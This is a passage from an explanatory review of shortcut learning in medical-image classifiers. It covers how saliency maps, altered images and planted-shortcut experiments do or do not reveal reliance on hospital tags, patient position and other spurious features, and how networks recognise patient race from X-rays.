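The researchers tested patient position in a similar way. Shoulders tended to touch the top of the frame in positive images and were slightly lower in negative ones. When the researchers moved the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, the log odds rose from −11.24 to −4.77. The network still classified the image as negative, with a probability of about 0.8 per cent, but again only four of 1,000 random patches had a greater effect.

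These edits are the strongest evidence in the audit, because the team changed the input and recorded how the network responded. The team used the saliency maps and altered images to choose which edits to try. An auditor could have tested the markers without any explanation method, since their role in pneumonia detectors was already known, but would have had less reason to try moving the shoulders.

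### When an external test shares the shortcut

The detectors did worse on external images, so an external test alone would have revealed a problem. DeGrave and colleagues argue that such a test would still have missed any shortcut that worked in both datasets.

Patient position was one such shortcut. The team averaged the images in each collection and saw similar differences in position between positives and negatives in both datasets. They also considered a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and networks trained to recognise either one did so with an AUC of at least 0.949 on external images. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both datasets, a detector could therefore score better on both by recognising men.

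The experiments on sex and beam direction show only that networks could use these features. To help a detector on both datasets, a feature must also be linked to COVID-19 in the same way in both, and beam direction was not. According to the figures that DeGrave and colleagues give for each collection, the beam entered from the front in 58 per cent of the Spanish positives and 5 per cent of the Spanish negatives. In the mixed-source data, the shares were 26 per cent in the positive collection and 40 per cent in the negative one. The Spanish pattern would therefore have misled a detector that learned it when it was used on the mixed-source images.

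The team concluded that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the detectors' performance. They reasoned that about half of it disappeared at new hospitals and that shortcuts shared across hospitals explained some of the rest. "A minority" is a judgement, because they did not measure how much of the rest came from shortcuts, and an AUC does not divide neatly into shares. Whatever the exact figure, shortcuts can account for part of a detector's score at a new hospital.

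The audit led to advice on collecting data, but the paper doesn't report a repaired detector. DeGrave and Janizek, both medical students and computer scientists, told Physics World that every hospital in a study should supply both COVID-positive and COVID-negative images. They also wanted clinicians to help identify likely shortcuts, and developers to audit models before anyone used them elsewhere.

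### Better data and the same suspicion

Harkness, Frangi and colleagues followed much of this advice in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024). They retrained ten published kinds of detector on 20,515 X-rays from British hospitals, 8,337 of them positive. They then tested the detectors on held-out images, on images from hospitals in Leeds, which they had excluded from training, and on images from a hospital in Granada, Spain.

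| Test images | Number of X-rays | AUC, lowest to highest of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out British images | 824 | 0.63–0.75 |
| Leeds | 11,204 | 0.65–0.78 |
| Leeds, without other kinds of pneumonia | 3,948 | 0.73–0.88 |
| Granada | 852 | 0.59–0.71 |

Many of the original papers reported AUCs above 0.90. When trained on data in which an image's source no longer indicated the diagnosis, no model came close to that on the held-out images, but none had a sharp drop in AUC at Leeds. The results were worse in Granada, although the hospital there counted an X-ray as positive only if it was taken within 24 hours of a positive laboratory test, whereas Harkness and colleagues allowed several weeks.

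The Leeds results, read as external tests usually are, would suggest that the detectors had learned the disease. Harkness and colleagues made saliency maps for the best of the ten, a network called Xception, using Leeds patients it had correctly identified as positive. The maps consistently highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. A finer-grained method also highlighted heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations.

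A breathing tube is a less obvious shortcut than a letter in the corner of the X-ray. It shows that the patient is very ill, and very ill patients in a pandemic are more likely to have the disease. But the doctors who inserted the tube already know that, so a detector that relies on it gives them little new information. The same pattern probably exists at other British hospitals, so testing the detector there would probably not reveal that it relies on the tube.

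The detectors may have used the direction of the X-ray beam in a similar way. Staff usually take the image from the front when a patient is too ill to stand in the standard position or is in isolation. Images taken from the front made up 83 per cent of the positives in the training data and 65 per cent of the negatives. A rule based only on beam direction would score an AUC of about 0.59, which is better than guessing but well below the best detector. Xception also gave more false alarms on images taken from the front.

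Cropping the X-rays to the lungs removes letters and corners, but it made the detectors slightly worse at Leeds. Harkness and colleagues suspect that this was because the networks had lost some of their shortcuts. Wires and tubes that cross the chest stayed in the picture, and the maps still highlighted them. The team did not erase a tube or swap an annotation to see whether the output changed, so their evidence that the detectors used these features is weaker than the evidence about markers in the earlier audit.

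Radiologists in Granada had found no sign of disease on 76 X-rays from patients with positive laboratory tests, and Xception missed 99 per cent of these cases. This was more reassuring than if it had detected most of them, because an auditor would then have had to ask whether it had found a sign unknown to radiologists or another shortcut. Xception also missed about 94 per cent of mild cases and a third of severe ones, and no explanation could make those failures acceptable.

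### Dermatologists describe what changed

Saliency maps are even less suited to skin cancer, because the signs dermatologists use overlap within a single mole and a highlight cannot separate them. In the 2023 preprint *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues instead used altered images and asked doctors to describe the changes. The journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). The group included all three researchers who carried out the COVID-19 audit.

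They audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, from harmless lesions that look like it. Two were smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, and two, DeepDerm and ModelDerm, came from academic research. The fifth was modeled on the winner of the 2020 SIIM-ISIC competition. None performed satisfactorily on 282 images that had not been used to train any of them.

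For each classifier, the team trained networks to produce two versions of a real photograph, one that the classifier labeled benign and one it labeled malignant. Unlike the GAN in the COVID-19 audit, these networks were trained together with the classifier, and the team designed the training so that the networks altered a feature only if doing so changed the classifier's output. Two dermatologists then independently reviewed thousands of image pairs in random order, without knowing which version the classifier had labeled malignant. They recorded which image looked more like melanoma and described every difference in their own words.

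Many of the criteria made medical sense. Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for all five classifiers, and it usually made them more likely to predict melanoma, as it would a dermatologist. Several also responded to irregular pigment networks or to more colours. The competition-style classifier used a bluish-white veil over the lesion, a recognised sign of melanoma. In one false alarm, the lesion was harmless but dark, with an irregular pigment network, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have taken a biopsy too.

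Other criteria had little to do with the lesion. Hair on the surrounding skin usually pushed the classifiers towards "benign" in images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. Scanoma and ModelDerm treated more visible grooves in the skin as a benign sign. Some classifiers responded to a pink tint across the whole image, which probably reflected lighting or camera settings.

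The team tested the effect of tint directly by shifting the colour of 20,260 images. A pinker tint made DeepDerm's predictions more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, as the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested. They could not test most of the other criteria this way because they had no reliable method for adding a feature such as an irregular pigment network without changing anything else.

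Even experts found some criteria hard to classify. Brown spots on the surrounding skin do not appear in guidelines for diagnosing melanoma, but they can indicate sun exposure, which raises the risk. Darker surrounding skin pushed the classifiers towards "malignant", most noticeably the competition-style one, whose training images showed only light skin. The altered images could not show whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or to poor lighting. Either would be a concern, because cameras often reproduce dark skin badly.

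Agreement with the dermatologists was also a poor guide to accuracy. Of the five classifiers, Scanoma's judgements matched theirs best, but others made better predictions. If "reasonable" means that a criterion agrees with expert knowledge, Scanoma looked the most reasonable, even though a patient would have had reason to prefer a more accurate classifier.

The method finds only differences that a dermatologist can see and describe, so it could miss a pattern that affects a network's output but means nothing to people. More realistic images may help with some of its other limits. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) produced altered photographs of the retina that experts could not tell from real ones. To get convincing disease features, however, they combined guidance from an ordinary classifier and one trained to resist tampering.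 An image made this way may look plausible but not fully reflect how the classifier that a hospital would use makes its decisions.

### The case for judging medical AI by results

Some critics think that medicine should spend less effort on explanations and more on checking results. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) objects to the demand that an expert system justify its advice by citing causes and the principles of its field, because medicine often lacks reliable knowledge of causes and manages without it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser although its mechanism is still uncertain. London argues that where theories are this incomplete, careful evidence that a treatment or a model works is worth more than an explanation of why it works, and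 that preferring explainable models to accurate ones could harm patients.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current explanation methods are too unreliable to support decisions about individual patients. They argue that thorough internal and external validation is a more direct way to reach the same goals, and they would not require explainability for clinical use. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* warns that saliency maps can also make people overrate a model through confirmation bias.

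The COVID-19 audit gives a reason not to rely on external validation, because a shortcut that also works at the test hospital can inflate the score there. Testing at more hospitals helps only if the shortcut fails at some of them. A detector that passed could still fail without warning when a hospital bought new X-ray markers or changed how staff position patients.

The reply is weaker when the evidence for a detector comes from a clinical trial. Researchers could compare patients whose doctors use the detector with patients whose doctors do not. A detector that mostly recognised very ill patients would give doctors little useful information, and a large enough trial would probably show no benefit, whatever the detector's AUC. London's examples are drugs, which ordinarily have to pass this kind of test. But trials are slow, and a hospital in the first months of a pandemic has to decide without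 one. Even a successful trial shows a benefit only under the conditions in which it took place.

The audit also does not show that explanations reliably find what external tests miss. The saliency maps did highlight the shoulders, a shortcut the two datasets shared. But DeGrave and colleagues identified sex as a possible shared shortcut by reasoning about the patients and then training a separate network to recognise it. An auditor could not tell from a map highlighting the chest that the network had detected the patient's sex or race.

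London is right that nobody should accept a detector just because its explanation looks sensible. The case for using explanations to find faults is stronger, because an auditor can test a suspicious highlight by editing that part of the X-ray and drop the suspicion if the output does not change. Ghassemi and colleagues criticize explanations of decisions about individual patients, so their criticism does not rule out this use.

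### What device regulators ask for

Guidance for medical devices puts performance evidence first. *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* (2021), issued by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the British medicines regulator, sets out ten principles. Under these principles, developers should keep test data independent of training data, include patients who represent the intended users, and test under clinically relevant conditions. Where a doctor works with the model, developers should also consider whether people can interpret its output.

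The same three regulators issued a set of principles, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, in 2024. They ask developers to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance and, "when available", its logic. A developer who cannot explain the logic can therefore still follow the principles, which are not binding. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation is binding and requires a clinical evaluation of safety and performance.

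DeGrave, Janizek and Lee went further and called for explainable AI to be a prerequisite for using machine-learning models in clinics. In the dermatology audit, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues make recommendations that are closer to existing practice. They ask regulators to check that test images resemble those the device will be used on, and to compare its performance across cameras, lighting and skin tones. That list of conditions came from the explanations, and a regulator could test for all of them without asking the developer to explain individual diagnoses.

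Neither approach protects people who use a product that no regulator has assessed. Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) reports that, as of February 2024, the FDA had not approved any image-based AI model for dermatology, although some had clearance in Europe. App stores nonetheless offered many such tools to consumers, who could photograph a mole in any light and get an answer without seeing a doctor.

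## Experiments that plant a shortcut and ask whether explanations reveal it

The audits of COVID-19 detectors found shortcuts, but without a complete list of what the detectors used, nobody could tell how many shortcuts the saliency maps had missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut in the training data. They then know what the model relies on and can check whether an explanation reveals it.

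*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) used this approach to resolve a conflict in earlier work. One explanation method had revealed that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them, but people in several user studies had struggled to find such faults using explanations. In many of the successful cases, the researchers had known or suspected the shortcut beforehand. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations would help an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag.

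### A tag, a pair of stripes and a blurred background

In the experiment, some networks sorted X-rays of children's hands into five stages of bone age, from infancy to after puberty. Others sorted knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis, and a third group recognised ten breeds of dog. The hand networks learned from 12,282 images and the knee networks from 5,778.

To produce a defective model, the researchers altered the training images of one class, such as the pre-puberty hands. They added a tag with the letters "MGH", added a pair of vertical stripes, or blurred the background. The tag and the stripes are easy to see, but a viewer may not notice the blur.

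The researchers then had to confirm that the network relied on the planted feature. They used this score:

score = P( model outputs class j once the feature is added | it did not output class j before )

Here j is the class that contained the planted feature in training. Suppose a model assigns 100 untagged hands to stages other than pre-puberty. If adding the tag makes it call 90 of them pre-puberty, its score is 0.90. A model counted as relying on the feature if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three features. Models in between belonged to neither group, so the results do not cover models that rely only partly on a feature.

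Adebayo and colleagues tested four feature attribution methods that produce saliency maps. The input gradient measures how quickly the output changes as each pixel gets brighter. SmoothGrad averages that gradient over 50 copies of the image, each with random noise added. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals while tracing the output back through the network.

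They also tested TCAV, a concept-based method. For each concept, an auditor collects images that show it and trains a linear classifier on the network's internal activity to separate them from other images. The classifier gives a direction v that represents the concept. The network's sensitivity to the concept is ∇f · v, the rate at which the output for a class changes as the internal activity moves in that direction. For the hand images, the concepts were the planted features and three kinds of anatomy that a radiologist had marked: the finger joints, the two forearm bones and the wrist.

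The last type was a training-data explanation based on influence functions, which rank the training images by how much each affects the network's error on a given test image.

### What the bone-age maps showed

Let D(x) be the saliency map of a defective model for an ordinary image x, and N(x) the map of a normal model. Let x⁺ be the same image with the planted feature, and t an ideal map that highlights only that feature. S is the structural similarity index, which compares two pictures and gives 1 if they are identical. The experiment used three main measures:

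- Known shortcut = S( D(x⁺), t ). A high score means that the map points to the tag when the tag is in the image and the model uses it.
- Cause for concern = S( D(x), N(x) ). A high score is bad, because the defective model's maps then look like a normal model's whenever the tag is absent.
- False alarm = S( N(x⁺), D(x⁺) ). A high score is bad here too, because a normal model's maps then look like those of a model that uses the tag.

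A variant of the false-alarm measure, S( N(x⁺), t ), compares the normal model's map directly with the ideal map of the tag. The average scores for bone age with a planted tag were:

| Method | Known shortcut | Cause for concern | False alarm | False alarm, against ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
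| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. On that scale, all four methods pointed to the tag at least moderately well when it was in the image. They failed with the blurred background, scoring 0.13 to 0.21 on the known-shortcut measure.

The false alarms are a more serious problem for an auditor who sees a highlighted tag. SmoothGrad's maps matched the ideal map with a score of 0.66 when the model used the tag and 0.53 when it did not. In the dog-breed task, input-gradient maps matched the ideal map better for normal models (0.76) than for defective ones (0.71). An auditor who relied on those maps alone could wrongly conclude that a sound model uses the tag.

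TCAV gave fewer false alarms. It detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts specifically, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they compared only the anatomical concepts, they found no significant difference between defective and normal models.

The training-data explanations also worked only when the test image had a tag. If the model relied on tags, more of the highest-ranked training images then had tags too. But a common measure of quality, the share of top-ranked images from the same class as the test image, was higher for the defective models. An auditor using that measure could have trusted a defective model more than a sound one.

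### Two hundred people judge a dog-breed model

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They told one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and left the other group uninformed. Participants saw the dog-breed model's predictions, either alone or with one type of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend using the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

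| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Defective model, not told | Defective model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

None of the uninformed groups conclusively rejected the defective model. Among those who knew what to look for, only participants with TCAV rejected it.

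Uninformed participants gave the defective model a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three types, and the paper marks the lower ratings as statistically significant. These participants may have noticed something wrong, or explanations may have made them more cautious in general. The group who saw influential training images also gave the normal model a 3, which suggests caution. One-point differences are hard to interpret, though, because informed participants without an explanation rated the defective model above the normal one.

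The paper's conclusion about unknown shortcuts depends heavily on its study of participants, because the cause-for-concern scores are inconclusive. Three of the four attribution methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 on bone age, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale. The defective and normal models therefore produced rather different maps even for images without a tag. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the maps would not alert a practitioner.

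That conclusion may still be right. An auditor usually has one model and no sound copy to compare it with, so the difference helps only if a single map looks wrong. Two normal models could also produce different maps if their training began from different random numbers, and the paper's tables don't include a score for such a pair. Only guided backpropagation, with a score of 0.75, produced maps that looked nearly the same for both models. This may be because methods of this type are insensitive to a network's later layers, as earlier research had found.

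The similarity scores don't measure what people would notice, and the study with human participants covered only dogs. Most people know that a tag has nothing to do with a dog's breed, so the participants could judge the shortcut once they found it. The study does not show how radiologists would respond to the bone-age maps.

### A trained classifier reads the explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain more information than the similarity measures detect. They tested the measures on two sets of made-up saliency maps, one with ideal content and one filled with random noise. The ideal maps scored 1.000 on the known-shortcut measure and the random ones 0.965. On the cause-for-concern measure, the scores were 0.991 and 0.996. These scores are so close that a reader could easily miss that the random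 maps were useless.

Their alternative replaces the human viewer with a classifier. They trained 100 networks that relied on a planted feature and 100 that did not, all on images of simple computer-generated shapes. The planted features were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe and random noise over the whole image. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to tell which kind of network an explanation came from. Its accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks is the Explainer Divergence Score, where guessing gives 0.5.

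The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier is as good as possible, its average loss in bits is

loss ≈ 1 − JS( P_D, P_N )

P_D and P_N are the distributions of explanations from defective and normal networks. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If they are identical, the classifier's loss is one bit, the same as for predicting a coin toss. The classifiers were rarely good enough for this approximation to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead.

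| Type of explanation | Flat shapes (dSprites) | Three-dimensional scenes (3dshapes) |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps (integrated gradients) | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

Surprisingly, the classifier identified defective networks at least 98 per cent of the time from saliency maps for three-dimensional scenes that lacked the planted feature and belonged to classes that had never contained it. People could see nothing wrong with these maps. For comparable images of flat shapes, the classifier's accuracy was only 59 to 69 per cent.

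These results contradict the claim that explanations carry no information about a shortcut that is absent from the image, but they do not give an auditor a way to find such a shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each planted feature, using explanations from dozens of networks that they knew to rely on it. An auditor who has never thought of hospital tags has no such set of networks for tags, so the classifier would have to recognise reliance on features that were not in its training data. The experiments also used shapes on a plain background, which are very different from X-rays.

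### Confirming a suspicion or discovering a shortcut

The two papers disagree less when confirming a suspected shortcut is separated from discovering an unsuspected one. An auditor who suspects a shortcut can check whether the model uses that feature, but otherwise has to find the feature first.

The advice in Adebayo and colleagues' paper applies to confirming a suspected shortcut, because users must already suspect a feature to make the choices each method requires. Users of saliency maps should choose images that contain that feature and explain the output for the class associated with it. Users of TCAV must name the concept, and users of influence functions need a test image that contains the feature.

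An auditor who has no particular shortcut in mind could inspect random images and hope to find one. If 5 per cent of images have a tag, the chance that at least one of 20 random images has it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If only 1 per cent have it, the chance is about 18 per cent. The auditor must also look at the map for the right class and notice the highlight, which may appear even when the model ignores the tag.

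Confirming suspected shortcuts is often enough where people understand a task well. Radiologists and engineers can list letters, wires and borders as possible shortcuts and test each one. In a domain where nobody knows which features should matter, any such list will be short and probably incomplete, so the auditor needs a method that proposes candidates. Someone must then decide whether each candidate is a shortcut or a valid sign that experts had missed. Adebayo and colleagues say this decision ultimately requires domain expertise, which is scarce in such domains.

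False alarms also do more harm there. Editing the image can show that a model doesn't use a tag it was suspected of using. But if the model does use an unfamiliar feature, editing cannot show whether the feature is legitimate, and a developer who treats it as a shortcut may retrain the model to ignore something useful.

ACE, an early attempt to discover concepts, divides images into segments and treats the recurring ones as concepts, so nobody has to name them. When Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step on their planted features, it isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

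### Letting language models name the candidates

*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) uses language models to suggest what sound-recognition networks rely on. The system divides a recording into pieces a tenth of a second long, silences different combinations of them and measures how the network's output changes. It then keeps the most important tenth of the recording and silences the rest. Six audio-language models describe what remains, and another language model looks for descriptions that recur across 30 recordings of the same class but not in other classes. The system keeps a description if at least three of the six models support it.

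The researchers tested the system on pairs of sounds that occur together in real recordings. For example, they trained one network on applause that always came with laughter and another on applause without laughter. They considered a shortcut learned if the network's recall was significantly lower when the accompanying sound was missing. They calculated recall by averaging the share of target recordings and the share of other recordings that the network classified correctly.

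| Sound to recognise | Accompanying sound | Recall with it | Recall without it | Descriptions the system produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter, applause |
| Bird | Wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Car | Male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid | Female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking, water splashing |
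| Dog | Clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

Four networks had learned the shortcut, and the system identified it specifically in three of them. For the bird network it produced only "continuous sound", so an auditor would have to listen to the recordings to identify the wind. One of the six models had named wind, but the rule requiring three to agree, which filters out invented sounds, also removed this correct answer. The dog network had not learned to use the clock, and the system did not mention a clock.

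Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but their scoring could hardly have detected any. A network trained without the planted shortcut passed if the descriptions included the right sound, whatever else they included. For the applause network trained without laughter, they also included "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion", and "beep" had more support than "applause". An auditor would have had to investigate all three. The researchers attribute the beeps to music that the silencing had cut short, and "explosion" to a misheard burst of clapping. They regard "beep" and "crowd noise" as evidence that the system can find shortcuts they did not plant. The crowd noise may be such a shortcut, but they did not remove it to see whether the network depended on it.

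### Checking whether the model uses the pattern

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) added that kind of check for networks that classify text. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as the second sentence containing "never". It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false.

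Because the patterns are code, a computer can apply them to thousands of examples and test whether each pattern is associated with a particular label. The word "never", for example, has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction, so if a third of the sentence pairs without it are contradictions, about 59 per cent of the pairs with it are. The test corrects for the number of patterns tried and requires each association to appear again in data that was set aside.

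A pattern in the data may still play no part in the model's decisions, so the next step examines the model. Among pairs that contain "never" but are not contradictions, a network that relies on the word should still answer "contradiction" unusually often. For patterns that pass this test, a language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and a second language model checks the result. The effect of an edit is

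Δp = p( label | edited text ) − p( label | original text )

The pattern counts as a criterion of the model if the average Δp is significantly negative and the drop exceeds a set minimum of 3 percentage points.

Ten patterns passed the statistical screen. Ravuru and Srivastava found that BERT, a widely used language network, relied on nine of them, and a related network called RoBERTa relied on six. Neither network relied on the pattern in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no", although its odds ratio was 10.01. BERT and RoBERTa learned different criteria from the same data, so finding the asthma pattern in the rule system did not prove that the pneumonia network had learned it too.

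In two collections of film reviews, the screen found words strongly linked to positive or negative labels, but none of the 13 that the researchers could test passed the editing check. They consider this result correct because the task is about words that express sentiment. An edited review still expresses the same opinion with other words, so a sound model should give the same answer.

The editing check also makes errors. Human auditors found that 94 of 100 accepted edits kept the correct label. If the other six changed the meaning, even a sound model should have changed its answer on them. At that rate, such edits could lower the average by up to 6 points, twice the minimum drop that counts as a finding. The system also often removes several patterns at once, so a measured drop may overstate the effect of each.

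The ten patterns are also a weak test of discovery. They include overlapping words and negation, which researchers had documented years earlier, and the language model that proposed them may have learned about them from published papers. The search was more impressive on a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or harmless. Six of the ten patterns it found there contained words for social groups. Together they covered six of the eight groups that human annotators had marked, although the search had no access to those annotations. A simple list of the ten words most strongly linked to the labels contained only insults.

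UNMASK will miss a shortcut that depends on topic, style or meaning, because such a shortcut cannot be written as a simple true-or-false rule. In one of the six parts of RewardBench2, a benchmark of human preferences between answers, none of 95 candidates passed the screen. Ravuru and Srivastava could not tell whether the data had no surface shortcuts or had some that their rules could not express. Sparse autoencoders, which look for recurring features inside a network, can also be used to search for shortcuts without listing the possibilities in advance.

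### Simple and complex shortcuts in images

For images, an established way to look for unsuspected shortcuts is Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. It makes a saliency map for every image and sorts the maps into groups. The similarity of maps hᵢ and hⱼ is often

sᵢⱼ = exp( −‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ² )

The distance inside the double bars is small when two maps highlight the same places, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls as that distance grows. If a network recognises some horses by their shape and others by a photographer's copyright tag, the two sets of maps should form separate groups. A person can then examine a few maps from each group instead of thousands.

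Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy under conditions closer to those in medicine, with few images and very strong shortcuts. Most of their datasets had 800 training images, with only eight from each group in which the shortcut didn't match the label. In the simplest task, a network had to classify a small square as bright or dark, and the brightness of the background nearly always matched the answer. The network was right on 97.5 per cent of the validation images, which had the same pattern, and on 51.1 per cent of a balanced test set.

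SpRAy failed to produce usable groups for four of the nine dataset versions. These included both versions of a task in which the network had to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was whether the person was a man or a woman. A network can infer this from a beard, make-up or the shape of the chin, so the maps do not form clear groups. Some of the successes required extensive tuning, and Delzer and Bender doubt that anyone could have repeated them without already knowing the shortcut.

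Experiments with planted shortcuts may overstate how well explanation methods work. A tag is small, stays in one place and belongs to one class, and Adebayo and colleagues kept only defective models that relied heavily on the planted shortcut. The COVID-19 detectors seem to have combined markers, posture and image borders with some real signs of disease. But whether a shortcut is visible and local probably matters more than whether it was planted. The planted blur was the hardest feature to find in the 2022 experiment. SpRAy produced usable groups for a small medical dataset with a natural shortcut, the larger size of egg follicles at a later stage of growth.

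Delzer and Bender also compared five ways of correcting a defective network. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender helped to develop, did best in six of the nine versions. It alters each image until the network changes its answer, and a teacher then judges whether the right answer has changed too. If it has not, the altered image is added to the training data with its original label. On the task with bright and dark squares, this raised accuracy on the balanced test set from 51.1 to 94.5 per cent, but it brought no improvement on one version of a task with breast cancer tissue.

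The method needs a teacher to supply the right answer for every altered image, but nobody has to name the shortcut in advance. In these experiments the teacher was another network, trained on data without the shortcut. A hospital would have to use an expert, so it could not use the method for a task that no expert can do.

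## Models that recognise a patient's race from medical images

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that neural networks can recognise a patient's race from an X-ray, which most radiologists believe to be almost impossible. Nobody could name the signal the networks used. When a model uses something easy to name, such as a hospital tag, a breathing tube or the word "never", an auditor can ask whether it should.

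The researchers treated race as a social category and used the race that patients reported. They trained networks on three large collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta. On held-out images, the networks distinguished Black, White and Asian patients with AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99. On images from hospitals that supplied no training data, the AUC for each group was 0.91 to 0.98. Other networks distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.96 on chest CT scans, about 0.9 on X-rays of the hand or neck, and 0.81 on mammograms.

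### Explanations the researchers tried

Gichoya and colleagues tested possible explanations by predicting race from a candidate feature alone, and by removing that feature from the images and predicting race from what remained. An explanation is less likely to be right if the AUC is low in the first test or high in the second.

| Candidate | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | Prediction from this alone | 0.55 |
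| Breast density and age | Prediction from these alone | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | Prediction from these alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body size | Prediction from these alone | 0.64–0.65 |
| Disease | X-rays with no finding only | 0.91–0.95 |
| Bone density | X-rays without their brightest areas | 0.95–0.96 |

However, a network trained on Boston images with the same mix of diseases in each racial group had an AUC of only 0.75. The article's main text does not explain the drop. Disease may have helped the other networks recognise race, or this network may have had fewer images to learn from. Body-mass index is also a crude measure, because it does not capture where a person carries fat and muscle, which an X-ray shows. Gichoya and colleagues accept that many weak features together could explain part of the networks' ability.

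They then degraded the images. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine detail, while a high-pass filter does the reverse. The networks could still recognise race after strong filtering of either kind, including in high-pass images that the team's radiologists could not recognise as X-rays. With images of 160 by 160 pixels the AUC was above 0.95, and with only 4 by 4 pixels the networks still did better than chance.

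The signal was also present in more than one region of the image. When the researchers divided X-rays into nine squares, removing any one square made little difference to performance. In most cases, a network given only one square did almost as well as one given the whole image. Networks could recognise race from the lungs alone, did better with everything except the lungs, and did best with the whole image.

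### Why saliency maps gave no answer

Gichoya and colleagues also made saliency maps, which they called "non-contributory" because no region consistently stood out. Blacking out the highlighted areas lowered the AUC, but never below 0.67.

The experiments with planted shortcuts showed that saliency maps can raise false alarms, but even a perfectly faithful map would have helped little here. Most of the image carried information about the patient's race, so the map would have highlighted most of it, and a radiologist looking at a highlighted lung would not have been able to see what in it indicated race.

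Some signals, like the differences in contrast between the COVID-19 collections, have no location in the image. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites research in which a model identified race from a histogram, which records how many pixels have each level of brightness but not where they are.

Part of the signal may come from how staff take the image. According to Sutariya and Petersen, a 2024 study by Lotter found that technical settings, such as the direction of the X-ray beam, contributed substantially to race recognition. Gichoya and colleagues had presumed that the Boston and Stanford hospitals X-rayed patients in the same way regardless of race. But the beam's direction partly reflects how ill a patient is, as in the COVID-19 data, so it can differ between racial groups without anyone considering race.

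Two other studies also suggest that models recognise race from something other than anatomy. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* examined ultrasound videos of the heart. Its models predicted age and sex well at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well. The researchers concluded that the models had inferred race from other known differences between the groups. *RadDiff* (2026) presents a system that describes differences between sets of X-rays in words. After comparing images of White and Asian patients, its developers attributed race recognition largely to non-biological cues. Such a description is a candidate explanation that still needs testing, like the "crowd noise" in the audio experiment.

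### Information a model holds and information it uses

These networks had been trained to recognise race. A diagnostic network has a different task, and it can hold information about race without using it.

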